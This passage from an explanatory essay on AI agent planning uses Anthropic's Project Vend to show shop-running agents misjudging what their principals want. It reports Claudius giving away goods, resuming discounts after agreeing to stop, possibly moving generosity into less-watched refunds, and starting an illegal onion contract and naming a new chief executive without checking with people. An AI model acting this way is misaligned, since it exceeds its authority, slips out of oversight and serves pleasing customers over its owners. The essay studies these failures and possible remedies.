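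Profit is much easier to measure than a good old age, though the goal still leaves some choices open, such as whether to give up money this month to keep customers for next year. Claudius did badly by almost any reading of the goal. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave other items away and let customers talk it into discounts. An employee questioned its discount for Anthropic staff, who made up 99 percent of its customers. Claudius praised the point and later announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

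In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better tools and added a chief executive, another AI agent that the staff named Seymour Cash (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). Cash's job was to put pressure on Claudius and set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week and making no sales at a loss. In one message, Cash set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, banned prices with a margin below 50 percent and required its own approval for every financial decision.

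These are bounded tasks with clear completion tests, but completing them would not necessarily "generate profits". A shop can reach $15,000 in revenue while losing money, and a ban on low margins could stop it from selling a popular drink that makes a small profit on every can. Cash had chosen these targets as means to the goal, and Claudius was supposed to meet them.

After Cash arrived as the new manager, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Some of the generosity may simply have moved from discounts to refunds, where nobody was watching for it. Since a refund gives up the whole price and a discount only part of it, the fall in discounts alone could overstate Cash's success. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on a customer, but approved about eight times as many.

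That ratio does not prove Cash was too lenient, since a good manager might approve eight reasonable requests out of nine. The refunds are better evidence of leniency, and Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of its chief executive. Losing weeks had become rare by the end of the phase, but newer models, better tools and customers tired of haggling could all have contributed. An agent with a narrower job did better than Cash. It designed and sold branded clothing and other merchandise, much of it at a decent profit, and left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink.

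Anthropic later let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test both versions of the shop in their newsroom, and the reporters also found ways to get things for free.

### Skill or values?

Better tools can fix failures like these only if they come from a lack of skill rather than from the wrong values. As with the book summaries, one can test which is the cause by giving the agent the missing fact and seeing whether it still chooses differently from its principal.

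The problem with the metal cubes was largely a lack of information, because Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes would cost. In the second phase, Anthropic made sure Claudius could always see what it had paid for its stock. Requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer was among the most effective changes. Prices rose and quoted delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic.

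The staff discount looks different, because Claudius had been told the relevant fact, agreed with it and went back to discounts anyway. Poor memory could explain some of this, since its notes held only part of its history. But Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them decide like "a friend who just wants to be nice". If so, Claudius was giving up profit to please customers, to a degree that Anthropic had never chosen for the shop. Anthropic eventually reduced the discounts with firmer instructions, which suggests that the models could resist customers once someone told them how much it mattered. Cash could not make that correction, because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

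In Anthropic's research system, each subagent condenses what it has read and passes the most important parts to the lead agent. The subagent therefore has to judge which findings matter.

That judgment can go wrong in either way. Suppose a study finds that a new fall alarm works in 95 percent of tests but that half of its users take it off at night. A model that leads with the 95 percent may have missed that most falls happen at night, which is a mistake about facts. Or it may have that fact and still rank the engineering result as more interesting than the users' habits. A colleague of the reader usually knows what the reader wants to find out, but a model with the same data may not have that information. One could separate these explanations by telling the model who will read the report and what they will use it for, then grading it again. If it then picked the right findings, it had lacked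 information about the readers' priorities rather than the ability to select findings.

### Showing the plan and asking at forks

The obvious remedy for a planner that makes value judgments is to show the principal its plan before work starts. This is easy, since lead agents like Anthropic's already write a plan. Helen could see that five subagents will research falls and none will research company, and change the plan before paying for anything.

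But a plan that looks sensible is easy to approve. The experiments on grouped lists suggest that Helen's view of the budget would depend partly on how many of its lines were for safety, and a single plan doesn't show her what she would be turning down. A second plan would help, especially if the lead agent wrote it for someone who ranks independence first. Helen could then see that the extra hours of care in the first plan cost about as much as the taxis in the second.

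Approval at the start also doesn't cover what the planner decides later. Deng and colleagues' system does better partly because it waits for results before splitting the rest of the job, so there is no complete plan to approve at the start. The lead agent would have to come back to Helen at *forks*, points where the choice depends on what she wants.

The lead agent can't ask at every step. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius sent Cash at least 900 requests about lenient treatment alone. A person who had to answer all of them would soon approve them without reading them, or stop using the system. A lead agent could instead compare the value of the person's time with the likely loss from guessing. Suppose it estimates a 30 percent chance that Helen would choose differently, and that a wrong choice would be as bad for her as losing £500. The expected loss from guessing is £150. If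 answering the question takes her ten minutes, which she values at £10, the agent should ask. If the wrong choice would be as bad as losing £5, the expected loss is only £1.50, and the agent should proceed without asking.

The agent needs some idea of Helen's global tradeoffs to estimate the £500, but a rough one is enough, since asking is worthwhile for any figure above about £33. Forming that rough idea is much easier than learning everything she cares about. The 30 percent is the weak point, because an agent that is sure it knows what she wants will put the chance near zero and never ask.

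In Project Vend, two AI agents failed to recognize a decision that they needed to check with a person. An engineer proposed that one of them, Claudius, agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Claudius and the other agent, Cash, liked the idea and began working out terms. Cash cancelled the deal after another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such onion contracts. Claudius had to check with a person before buying anything, but neither agent saw anything to ask about before making this promise. Claudius also accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how a large group of colleagues had voted on a name for the chief executive. It then announced that an employee called Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in.

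A fixed rule about when to ask, such as "ask a person before agreeing to any contract", would have caught the onion problem because it doesn't depend on the agent noticing that something is wrong. Such rules work best for choices that someone can list in advance, like contracts, purchases and changes of management. A lead agent's decision to research five kinds of fall and nothing about companionship is harder to catch with a rule, because the decision looks routine.

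### Judgment where instructions run out

Developers can also try to give the planner better judgment for cases its instructions don't cover. Anthropic's engineers mostly took this approach with their research system. They studied the strategies that skilled human researchers use and wrote them into the agents' instructions, preferring good habits to rigid rules. One such habit is recognising when to study one topic in detail and when to cover many.

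A developer who relies on a model's judgment concedes much of the objection to decomposition. If a model has to act well when its instructions don't settle a choice, it needs some idea of what its principal values, however small its task. The engineers took the opposite approach with effort, writing rules because the lead agent judged it poorly. Both approaches can be right, because a developer can write down how many searches a simple fact deserves but not what every user's father needs.

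When its instructions for running the shop didn't cover a decision, Claudius used its own judgment and favoured whoever was asking for a discount. The newer models in the second phase ran the shop better, but Anthropic found that staff could still exploit the same eagerness to please. Any model trained to satisfy the people it talks to could make the same mistake.

Better judgment would not resolve Helen and Tom's disagreement either. Avoiding harm favours the morning carer, and respecting their father's independence favours the taxis to the club. If Helen has never said what she wants, a model that tries to follow her wishes has to ask or infer them. If she writes on the evening after her father falls, nearly everything in her message will be about safety. A model that takes this as her settled view will book the carer, though by the weekend she might have preferred the taxis.
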